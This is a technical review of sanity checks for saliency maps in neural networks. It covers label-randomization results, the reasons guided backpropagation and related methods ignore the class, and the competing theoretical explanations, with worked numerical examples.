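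Adebayo and colleagues explain the purpose of this test with a medical example. Suppose someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans and retrained the network on them. If the map for a scan stayed the same, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It was run on a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and on a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, with 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units. When trained on the correct MNIST labels, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and the perceptron 98.7%.

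### Results for each method

The gradient map changed substantially, as did the SmoothGrad map, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected.

The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly. But for a test image of the digit 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores across most of the digit. Someone who saw only this map would have little reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing about zeros.

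The results were similar for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often a black one) to the actual image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, but they also saw it on Fashion-MNIST.

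The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same pictures to pass or fail each method. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM pass because their maps look more random after the labels are shuffled, while guided backpropagation and the methods that multiply by the input fail because the 0 is still visible. These results are a matter of judgement, because Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map has to change. In their abstract, they call some methods "independent" of the data, which is a stronger claim than their description of guided backpropagation in this test. Chaszczewicz (2023) goes further in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writing that the maps from the two networks look very similar for most methods. It would be more accurate to say that the guided backpropagation map changes, but not enough to alert a viewer.

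*Trustworthy Machine Learning* also states that a network trained on random labels should return uninformative explanations. This requirement is too strong, because such a network still computes its answer from the pixels, and a correct map would show which ones. The test only requires this map to differ from the map for the network trained on the true labels.

### Why the gradient map depends on the labels

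Labels do not appear in the formula for any of these maps. They affect the weights during training, and the maps depend on the weights. For a perceptron with two hidden layers, like the one in the test, the gradient of the logit for class c is

∂S_c/∂x = W1ᵀ · D1 · W2ᵀ · D2 · w_c,

where W1 and W2 hold the weights of the hidden layers and w_c holds the weights that lead to the logit. D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The image affects the gradient only through D1 and D2, that is, by determining which units are active. Everything else in the formula comes from training, so different labels lead to a different map.

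A linear model has no D1 or D2, so its gradient is just its weights. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if these weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, while Integrated Gradients gives a noisy version of the input image.

Guided backpropagation uses the same weights, so a map that depends on the weights may still change little. A large change may also have causes other than the labels. Retraining the network on the correct labels from a different random start would also change its weights, and probably its gradient maps to some extent. Adebayo and colleagues did not report this comparison, so their result does not show how much of the change in the gradient maps is due to shuffling the labels.

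### How multiplying by the input hides the change

A linear model with three pixels shows why the digit stays visible in some maps. Suppose training on the true labels gives the weights (1, −3, 2), training on shuffled labels gives (−2, 1, −3), and the image has the pixel values (10, 1, 0).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, true labels | 1 | −3 | 2 |
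| Gradient, shuffled labels | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient times input, true labels | 10 | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, shuffled labels | −20 | 1 | 0 |

For n pixels without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. The absolute values of the gradient maps are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), which are also the ranks. The differences are −1, 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 6. The correlation is therefore 1 − 36/24 = −0.5, so the pixel rankings differ greatly between the two networks.

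The gradient-times-input maps are (10, 3, 0) and (20, 1, 0) in absolute values. The pixels rank in the same order in both maps, so the rank correlation is +1. The first pixel is ten times as bright as the second, and the second pixel's weight isn't large enough in either network to make up for that. The third pixel is black, so its product is 0 in both maps, even though it has the largest weight in the network trained on shuffled labels.

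If the signs are kept, the rank correlation is −1 for both pairs of maps. The products therefore differ only in sign, and this difference is not visible when the maps show absolute values.

The input hides the change more when the pixel values are more unequal. With the image (2, 1, 0), the correlation between the absolute values of the two products falls from +1 to +0.5. With (1, 1, 1), the products equal the gradients, so the correlation is −0.5 again.

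MNIST is an extreme case because most of each image is black. Suppose that 150 of an image's 784 pixels (28 by 28) are not black, and that two gradient-times-input maps have nothing in common except the zeros at the other 634. With absolute values, these zeros share the lowest rank in both maps, which produces a rank correlation of about 0.985 even if the maps order the remaining 150 pixels independently. If the signs are kept and positive and negative scores are equally common, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is 0. A high correlation with absolute values on MNIST may therefore reflect only the black background.

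Integrated Gradients behaves the same way. In a linear model the gradient is the same at every point of the path, so the map is (x − x̄) times the weights, where x̄ is the baseline. With a black baseline, this is exactly gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues print half this value, but a constant factor does not affect the ranks.)

Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect in ImageNet photographs, which have fewer zeros than MNIST digits. They multiplied the photographs by pairs of random vectors, which stood in for two unrelated gradients, and compared the products. The photograph dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods that multiply the input by the gradient could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks noisy, as it usually does.

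### Repetitions on digits and text

The three-pixel example implies that the digit should vanish from the map if one removes the multiplication. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this on MNIST in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They trained a network on randomised labels and computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor x − x̄. The input was still visible in the maps with the factor, but the maps without it had almost no structure from the input and looked random. Adding SmoothGrad to both versions gave the same result.

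This is good evidence that the surviving shape comes from multiplying by x − x̄ and not from the averaged gradient, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues judged the MNIST maps by eye. They recommend computing a map both with and without this factor to see how much it contributes to the picture. Another baseline would not solve the problem. With a white baseline, x − x̄ is zero on the white strokes but not on the background, so the digit would appear as a blank shape surrounded by noise.

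Kokhlikyan and colleagues also retrained BERT, a language model, on randomised labels for classifying sentences as positive or negative. The Integrated Gradients maps of the two networks looked quite different even with the factor. Each token (a word or part of a word) enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores of each token's numbers. They suggest that positive and negative scores cancel in this sum. Also, unlike the strokes of a digit, the numbers have no visible outline that could survive in the map.

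BERT's maps were about as good after retraining as before on two measures of quality. One of them, infidelity, measures how far a map's scores are from predicting how the output changes when the input does. A map can therefore describe a badly trained network as well as it describes a good one. The label test only shows whether the map differs between the two networks.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, had already repeated the test with an AlexNet trained to more than 98% accuracy on shuffled MNIST labels. In their example, a 3 was still visible in the gradient-times-input map. They proposed a method that computes this map for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. It keeps the chosen class's score if it is positive and no other class has a higher one, or if it is negative and no other class has a lower one. It sets all other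 pixels to zero. This removed the 3 from the map.

Their explanation for this success also implies that a method can pass the test too easily. If the gradients of k classes behave like random vectors, the chosen class wins a given pixel with probability 1/k, so with ten classes about 90% of the map is blank. The map then differs greatly from a properly trained network's map, but mainly because it is nearly empty.

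*GAM* (2021) introduced another gradient-based method and tested it with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on MNIST. The map was adequate after training on true labels and failed after training on random ones, which the paper counted as a pass. Like the 3 in Gupta and Arora's experiment, this is a single example chosen for a paper proposing a new method, so it adds little to the original evidence.

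### A different verdict on object detectors

The repetition that differs most from the original tests object detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues trained the SSD detector, built on VGG-16, on sonar images of marine debris such as chains and drink cartons. They trained a second copy with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates, stopping when it reached a mean average precision of 80% on the training images. Mean average precision rewards both correct classes and well-placed boxes.

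They compared guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each, and concluded that none of the four failed. The maps from the detector trained on random labels were smoother, and those from the properly trained one had sharper features. The change was substantial for a chain, but for some other objects the maps differed only in texture and in the strength of the scores.

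In the examples for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the highest scores in the two detectors' maps differed by a factor of more than a trillion. Rank correlation doesn't reflect this difference, and a viewer would miss it if the maps were rescaled to the same brightness and shown without the numbers beside them.

Guided backpropagation therefore fails in one study and passes in the other, although both groups saw its maps change. Padmanabhan and colleagues counted any clear difference in features, texture or strength as a pass, while Adebayo and colleagues also considered whether the badly trained network's map still looked convincing. By Padmanabhan's looser standard, guided backpropagation would arguably have passed on MNIST too. In the detector study, the boxes changed along with the class labels, so the result can't be attributed to the class labels alone.

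### Partly wrong labels

Real datasets usually have only a few wrong labels. A map that changes when the network is trained on completely random labels might look the same when 5% of the labels are wrong, even if the network has learned a wrong pattern from those errors.

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, came closest to testing this. They used networks that take in a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. One task was to decide whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, so the correct explanation is known in advance to be the atoms in the ring. They shuffled the labels in a fraction of the training set, ranging from 0% to 100%, and measured both the network's performance on new molecules and how accurately each explanation method picked out the right atoms.

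A faithful method's explanations should get worse as the network does. For a graph convolutional network on the benzene task, this happened with class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies the last layer's activations by the weights that lead to the class score. The accuracy of gradient times input was not strongly correlated with the network's performance. Across the tasks, CAM had the highest overall correlation between explanation accuracy and network performance.

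This is a stricter test than the original because it measures whether the map gets worse as the network does, not only whether it changes. However, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did not include the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, and it is unclear whether their results carry over to photographs. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists their partial shuffling and the full version as two forms of the same test.

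Another useful variant would swap two labels consistently, so that every 3 in the training set is called a 5 and every 5 a 3. The retrained network should compute nearly the same thing as before, with the two logits exchanged, so its map for "5" should resemble the old map for "3". Sensitivity to training labels here reduces to sensitivity to class, and guided backpropagation's maps should barely change, since they are nearly the same for every class. A complete shuffle can't reveal this, because it changes the features inside the network as well as the meaning of the outputs.

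### Large datasets

Adebayo and colleagues ran the original label test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although they used Inception v3 on ImageNet for their parameter randomization test, which replaces learned weights with random ones. The randomization test needs no further training, while the label test requires a second network that has memorised the whole training set. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the marine debris images for the label test because training a detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, would have taken too long.

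The need to retrain the network for the label test affects which test people run. The example notebooks that Adebayo and colleagues published with their code cover only the parameter test. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, also checks its maps by randomising weights. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary for calling a method an explanation. But the failures it highlights come from the parameter test, and they include deconvolution, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test.

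The small datasets matter most for the methods that multiply by the input, because the black background of MNIST exaggerates the similarity between their maps. They also matter for the gradient, which passes through all of the network's early filters. A small network that memorises 60,000 digits may change these filters more or less than a large one that memorises over a million photographs, so we cannot infer from the substantial change on MNIST how large the change would be for an ImageNet classifier.

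## Why do guided backpropagation and deconvolution give clear pictures that ignore the class?

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution delete negative signals on the way back to the pixels, which removes most of what distinguishes one class from another. The result is a sum of many filters with positive weights. The filters active on an image patch point, on average, in the direction of that patch, so their sum looks like the image, whichever logit the backward pass started from. Deconvolution doesn't explicitly restrict the sum to active filters, but max-pooling largely does.

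Nie and colleagues proved the result for guided backpropagation in networks with random weights. No equally clean proof exists for trained networks, and later work has proposed other mechanisms.

### Random filters add up to the image

Nie and colleagues start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Because the network is untrained, any recognisable structure in its saliency maps must come from the input image, the architecture or the backward rule.

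Let y be the list of p pixel values in one patch of the image. For a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels, p is 27. A filter w is active on the patch if w·y is positive. Let V be the weight that connects this filter, at this position, to the logit. The filter contributes max(V, 0)·w to the guided backpropagation map if it is active, and nothing otherwise.

To find the average contribution, split each filter into a part along y and a part at right angles to y. The parts at right angles point every way equally often, so they average to zero. The part along y has a length t, which is Gaussian with standard deviation c. It is positive for every active filter, and inactive filters count as zero, so its average is

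∫₀^∞ t · e^(−t²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dt = c/√(2π) ≈ 0.4c.

Once the ReLU has set the inactive filters to zero, the average filter is therefore a vector of length c/√(2π) that points exactly along y. By the same integral, the average of max(V, 0) is also c/√(2π). Since V and w are independent, the average contribution of a filter is the product of the two averages.

| Method | Average weight from the logit | Average filter | Average contribution |
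|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) along y | 0 |
| Deconvolution | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) along y | c²/(2π) along y |

The gradient keeps the signs of V, so its positive and negative weights cancel on average. Deconvolution keeps the inactive filters, and these cancel the active ones. In both cases only random fluctuations are left, and the map is noise. (The formula that Nie and colleagues print for the gradient's noise has a small extra term that depends on the patch. It arises because they model an inactive filter as losing only its part along y, whereas the ReLU deletes the whole filter. With the whole filter deleted, the noise is equally strong in every direction.)

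Guided backpropagation needs both conditions. Each filter's average contribution to the picture does not depend on the class, because every logit's weights come from the same distribution. The random fluctuations around this average differ between logits, but with N filters they grow only as √N, while the shared part grows as N. With a hundred times as many filters, the difference between two classes is therefore ten times smaller relative to the picture they share.

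The last step puts the patches back in their places and adds them up. Each patch y is first scaled to length 1, giving y/‖y‖. If all patches have about the same length before scaling, the map is proportional to the image except near the border. Nie and colleagues assume this, but the patches of real photographs vary in length. A dim patch has a small ‖y‖, so dividing by it brightens the patch. The theorem's map of a photograph with deep shadows would therefore look like the photograph with its local brightness evened out, which is still easy to recognise.

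### How many filters it takes

The theorem requires "sufficiently many" filters. Nie and colleagues use a known bound on how fast averages converge to show that bringing the error in the average filter below ε takes on the order of p/ε² filters. For a 3 by 3 colour patch, p = 27, so an error of 0.1 gives 27/0.01 = 2,700, which is why they estimate on the order of a thousand. With c = 1, the average filter has a length of about 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is about a quarter of that length.

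In practice, far fewer filters are enough. For filters of 7 by 7 colour pixels, the bound is about 14,700 filters, but Nie and colleagues used only 256, moved in steps of two, in the random network. When they gave it a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided backpropagation map was still recognisable, while deconvolution and the gradient gave noise, as the theorem predicts. One reason is that the patches overlap, with each pixel in about a dozen of them, so the errors partly average out. Another is that a person can recognise a cat in a fairly noisy picture.

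The bound also explains why fully connected networks behave differently. Each hidden unit in such a network sees the whole image, so p is 150,528 instead of 27 or 147, and the bound rises to about 15 million hidden units. Nie and colleagues tried 4,096, and all three methods gave noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, which lowers the bound to about 1.2 million, and used 70,000 hidden units. The guided map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Clear pictures therefore depend on small filters as well as on the deletion of negative signals. A network without small filters could in principle produce them too, but it would need an unrealistic number of hidden units.

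### An example with sixteen filters

A two-dimensional example shows the cancellation. The input is (1, 0), and the hidden layer has eight filters of length 1, pointing at 0°, ±45°, ±90°, ±135° and 180°. Each filter appears twice, as copy 1 and copy 2. Only the filters at 0° and ±45° are active on this input. The filters at ±90° receive exactly zero, which does not count as active.

For class A, every filter in copy 1 has an output weight of +1. Every filter in copy 2 has −1, except the one at 45°, which has −3. For class B, every filter in copy 2 has +1, and every filter in copy 1 has −1, except the one at −45°, which has −3.

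In the gradient map for class A, the active filters of copy 1 add up to

(1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) + (0.71, −0.71) = (2.41, 0),

and those of copy 2 to

−(1, 0) − 3·(0.71, 0.71) − (0.71, −0.71) = (−3.83, −1.41).

The total is (−1.41, −1.41). The same calculation for class B gives (−1.41, 1.41).

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1.41, −1.41) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Deconvolution | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
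| Guided backpropagation | (2.41, 0) | (2.41, 0) |

The two gradient maps are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. They are also correct, since a small increase in the second pixel lowers the logit for A and raises the logit for B. Guided backpropagation gives both classes the same map, which is the input times 2.41. Only the two weights of −3 distinguish A from B, and the rule deletes them. Guided backpropagation also marks the first pixel as strongly positive, although increasing that pixel lowers both logits. Deconvolution adds up all eight filters of one copy, active or not, and they cancel exactly.

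Guided backpropagation ignores the class when each class has many positive weights spread evenly over the active filters. A large network has thousands of such weights, but a network with three hidden units has too few, so its guided map can depend on the class, as the smaller examples earlier showed. The map would also depend on the class if a third class had a single positive weight, on the 45° filter of copy 1. Its guided map would then be (0.71, 0.71), which is not a multiple of the input.

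### How max-pooling rescues deconvolution

Deconvolution gives clear pictures on VGG-16, although by this reasoning it should always give noise. Nie and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling. Inactive units output zero, so the largest value in a pooling window almost always belongs to an active unit, and max-pooling sends the backward signal only to that unit. This restores the information about which units were active, which deconvolution discards at the ReLU, and makes its formula nearly the same as that of guided backpropagation.

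If each unit were active with probability one half, independently of its neighbours, all four units in a 2 by 2 window would be inactive only 1 time in 16. In a real network this happens more often, because neighbouring units take input from overlapping patches and tend to be inactive together.

We can add pooling to the example by pairing each filter with its opposite and keeping only the larger activation in each pair. (Real max-pooling compares neighbouring positions of one feature map, but the effect on the backward pass is similar.) This keeps the filters at 0°, 45° and −45°. The two at ±90° tie at zero, so the software has to pick one, say the filter at 90°. Deconvolution now gives (2.41, 0) + (0, 1) = (2.41, 1) for both classes. The first term has the direction of the input, and the second is an error from the pair with no active filter.

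Adding more filters does not eliminate these errors. Some windows have no active unit, and in others some active units are not selected because a neighbour has a larger value. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is why deconvolution maps have a texture-like pattern that guided backpropagation maps lack.

When they added a max-pooling layer to the random network, the deconvolution map of the cat became recognisable, while the other two maps did not change. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which has both pooling and many layers, deconvolution and guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise. The result also explains why deconvolution failed on the network without pooling that Springenberg and colleagues used in 2014.

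### Edges from a single filter

Adebayo and colleagues analysed an even simpler network, for which the saliency map shows only edges rather than the whole image. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies the ReLU, and adds up all the outputs. If a(i, j) is 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the nine filter weights, each multiplied by the value of a at the filter position where that weight touches the pixel.

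The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of nine neighbouring positions are active. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, so the map has at most 512 different values. All nine positions are in the same state inside a uniform region, so every pixel there gets the same value. The pattern changes across an edge, which changes the value.

For example, suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and the filter is (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The outputs are 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, so only the two positions at the step are active. The gradient is 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, which is nonzero only around the step. A step of 10 would give the same map because the same positions would be active.

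This map is the true gradient, but it isn't noisy. The network sums its outputs with weights of +1, so no negative signal reaches the ReLU in the backward pass. Guided backpropagation therefore removes nothing and gives the same map. Deconvolution ignores which ReLUs were active and gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 everywhere. So the noise of gradient maps in larger networks cannot come from convolution and ReLUs alone. It also requires output weights of both signs, which this network lacks.

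Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure produces the edges, but only conjecture that something similar happens when many layers are stacked. Since the network has one output, it can't be used to compare classes.

### What training changes

Training makes the filters in the first layer of an image classifier respond mostly to edges in various orientations. If all the filters lie within a narrow range of directions, some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map, an effect Nie and colleagues describe as "dead zones". A patch of plain wall contains no edge, so it disappears at the first layer. Higher layers remove patches whose patterns they do not respond to. Guided backpropagation of a trained network therefore recovers only part of the image, mainly the outlines and texture of the main object.

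To find out which layers do the filtering, they computed guided maps for partly trained VGG-16 networks. In one series, they loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, more of the background vanished. Once the trained weights reached the start of the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the map was almost the same as in the fully trained network, even though the fully connected layers were still random. Those layers turn features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on them can carry little information about the class.

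In the other series they randomised only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. Randomising the first layer made the map blurry. Randomising the layer at the start of the third group gave a sharp map that showed much of the background, and randomising the one at the start of the fifth group gave a sharp map with no background. Early layers therefore matter more for the picture than late ones.

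A guided map of a trained network still differs from the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared it with a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour. The filter marked every change in brightness from left to right, including those in the background, while the guided map left out part of the background. What the map leaves out depends on the learned convolutional filters, so the map contains information about the network, but very little about the class. The results for ResNet-50 were similar, apart from a grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the connections that skip layers.

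Their mathematical argument for trained networks is weaker than their theorem. They plotted the incoming weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly the same narrow bell curve for both. They infer that the backward pass gives almost the same picture for any unit in the layer, and that a class's map, as a positively weighted average of these pictures, looks the same too. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and still connect to entirely different features. The plain gradient passes through the same weights, and its maps do differ between classes. The weight distributions alone therefore do not establish that the maps will be similar, and the similarity must come from deleting the negative signals.

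### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues use a different theorem to explain the same failure in Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. If three inputs to a unit contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and none of its score. We can write this step as a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass as a product of such matrices, C = Z₁·Z₂·…·Zₙ. The map is C·v, and the class being explained enters only through v, the vector at the top.

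According to the theorem, a product of non-negative matrices tends towards rank 1 as the number of matrices grows. A rank-1 matrix has the form c·γᵀ, so C·v = c·(γᵀv). Since γᵀv is a single number, the map points in the direction c whatever v is, and the class can change only the map's strength and sign. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength.

The proof tracks the columns of the matrix product. The columns of the first matrix are non-negative, so they lie within a cone in the positive quadrant. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces them with positive mixtures of the old columns, which stay inside the cone. The cone never widens as more matrices are multiplied, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to a single line.

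In a numerical example, a matrix passes two thirds of each value to the same position and one third to the other. The two starting signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles.

| Layers passed | First signal | Second signal | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |

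After three layers, the two signals are almost the same. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix that rotates every vector by 90° has a negative entry, and it keeps two perpendicular signals perpendicular through any number of layers.

The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit and that this limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The right-angle condition excludes the identity matrix, which is non-negative but leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The theorem also concerns infinitely many matrices, so it doesn't establish whether 16 layers are enough. Sixt and colleagues tested this by simulation, using random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16. The columns approached each other exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they were the same to within rounding error.

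Convolution makes the signals become alike more slowly. A 1 by 1 filter doesn't mix neighbouring positions, so the signals become alike only within each position. The class can still make one region stronger than another. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters mix positions gradually, but the last convolutional layers in ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few of these filters in a row connect almost all of them.

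### Measuring how fast signals become alike

To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with two random vectors and propagated each back to the input. At every layer along the way, they recorded the cosine of the angle between the two signals, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. If the cosine reaches 1, anything above the chosen layer can change only the map's strength and sign. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images.

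On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all the methods with a modified backward rule reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that equals gradient times input. The positive-only version of LRP was among the fastest to approach 1. Its median came within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, the altered method converged like the others. This is good evidence that the interaction keeps a map sensitive to the class.

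Guided backpropagation and deconvolution also converged in these measurements, but the theorem does not apply to them. They keep the signs of the network's weights, so their matrices have negative entries. They also delete signals based on the signals' own signs. No fixed matrix C can describe this, because the deleted signals differ between class A and class B. In the sixteen-filter example, guided backpropagation gave the same map for A and B but a different one for the third class, whereas a rank-1 matrix would have given the same direction for every class. Sixt and colleagues leave these two methods to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, with which their results agree.

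They also reject Gu and colleagues' earlier explanation that LRP is insensitive to the class because it does not use the ReLU's pattern of active units or the pooling positions. Guided backpropagation uses both and is just as insensitive.

### Alignment with the input

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) object that this leaves separate theories for guided backpropagation and LRP, although their maps look much alike. They propose a single mechanism for both methods, as well as for RectGrad and Deep Taylor Decomposition.

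Their theory concerns input alignment, the cosine between a map and the image. They define a "negative filtering rule" as any backward rule that deletes terms from the gradient's calculation so that the signal's inner product with the layer's input increases. Guided backpropagation is such a rule because it deletes negative signals. At any layer, this inner product is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's activation times the signal arriving there. Activations are positive, so each negative signal makes a negative term, and deleting it raises the sum. In the sixteen-filter example, the inner product of map and input rises from −1.41 with the gradient to 2.41 with guided backpropagation. RectGrad deletes terms in which activation times signal falls below a threshold, and the positive-only version of LRP deletes negative weights.

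Deconvolution comes close to fitting the definition but does not, since it adds the terms of inactive units instead of only deleting some. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which introduced RectGrad, shows that the guided backpropagation map equals RectGrad with a threshold of zero, once the map is multiplied by the input and negative results are removed. The same holds for deconvolution if a tiny positive number is also added to every activation, so that inactive units count as active.

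Zheng and colleagues first extend the theorem on random networks from Gaussian weights to any isotropic weights, meaning weights with no preferred direction. In a network with one hidden layer and enough filters, every negative filtering rule returns the input.

The second theorem concerns deeper networks. Nie and colleagues had argued that the signal arriving at the first layer of a deep random network still behaves like independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, so that the argument for three layers carries over. They neglect the influence of any single weight on whether its unit is active, but these small influences add up over many filters and make the active filters point along the patch. After one layer of guided backpropagation, the signal already resembles that layer's activations, so it isn't independent of them.

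Zheng and colleagues show that this dependence helps align the map with the input. Suppose the filters have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the signal at each active filter is proportional to its activation, the map is as close to the input as these filters allow. For example, if two active filters have activations 3 and 1, the input in terms of these filters is (3, 1). Weighting the filters by their activations returns (3, 1) exactly, while weighting them equally returns (1, 1), whose cosine with the input is 4/√20 ≈ 0.89. Each layer that applies the rule passes a better signal to the layer below, so the alignment builds up from layer to layer.

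The forward pass produces the same activations whichever class is being explained, so the more the backward signal resembles those activations, the less information it retains about the chosen class. Zheng and colleagues mainly discuss why the maps change little when the weights are randomized, but their mechanism explains the insensitivity to the class just as well.

They tested the build-up on VGG-16 by using a modified rule in only the top few layers and the ordinary gradient below. The cosine between map and image rose steadily with the number of modified layers for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP. The cosine was much higher with random weights than with trained ones. Trained filters are less perpendicular and vary more in length, so they meet the conditions of the second theorem less well.

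Zheng and colleagues also started the backward pass from a layer's own activations instead of from a logit, which gives perfect alignment at that layer. With a trained VGG-16, the resulting pictures kept background details that the ordinary maps had lost, such as branches behind a bird, but like those maps they had no colour. The lowest layers must therefore discard the colour, and the higher layers the background. This fits the results from partly trained networks, whose pictures kept less background when more of the convolutional layers were trained.

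### Testing the theories against each other

Zheng and colleagues designed several experiments in which their theory and the older ones would predict different results.

The first used three kinds of random weights for VGG-16: Gaussian weights, weights spread evenly over a ring (isotropic but not Gaussian), and weights with each entry drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of the last kind fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners, so some directions are more common than others. Gaussian and ring weights gave about the same alignment. Uniform weights did considerably worse with every method and distorted the colours.

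The result for the ring confirms that Gaussian weights are not necessary. This is consistent with the proof by Nie and colleagues, which shows only that Gaussian weights are sufficient. The poor result for uniform weights is harder to explain than Zheng and colleagues suggest. When a patch has many values of similar size, the sum w·y is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so the average active filter points almost along the patch even with uniform weights. A lack of isotropy should therefore matter little in a layer with hundreds of inputs, and something else may have contributed to the drop.

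The second experiment tested the theorem on non-negative matrices. Zheng and colleagues took the theorem to mean that the map should stay the same however the weights of the top layers are changed. They compared two ways of changing these weights in a trained VGG-16. One replaced the weights with Gaussian random numbers. The other removed most of them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer (about 10 out of 4,096) and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps kept their content with random weights but lost much of it when most weights were removed.

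This is expected if the picture comes from adding up many filters. Random weights still provide plenty of positive signals, while a few surviving weights do not, much like the single positive weight of the third class in the example. The experiment is limited evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or with perpendicular columns, and removing nearly all the weights pushes the matrices towards these cases. But it does show that a guided map can react to the top layers. The method's insensitivity depends not only on its rule but also on how many positive signals those layers send down.

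A third experiment tested whether the maps depend on large activations. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) had argued that units with large activations tend to contribute strongly to the output even when the layers above them are random, so any explanation will keep highlighting the same regions. Zheng and colleagues computed maps of VGG-16 from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed noticeably for layers near the input, but the difference shrank to nothing for higher layers. Large activations are therefore not needed to produce the familiar picture from the top of the network, though they may still matter near the input.

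### Where the class information goes

If positive signals alone carry the scene, the class information should lie in how positive and negative signals cancel. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) provides evidence of this from four trained networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base. Shu turned each channel (feature map) of the last convolutional stage into a picture by sending its activations back through the true derivatives, with a learned correction of brightness and contrast between stages. The picture for a class is the sum of these pictures, each multiplied by its channel's weight for that class.

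Shu split this sum into the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights. Both halves showed the whole scene and had about the same share of their energy (the sum of squared pixel values) on the object. This share was substantially higher in the complete sum. The two halves contain much the same background, which cancels when they are added with their signs.

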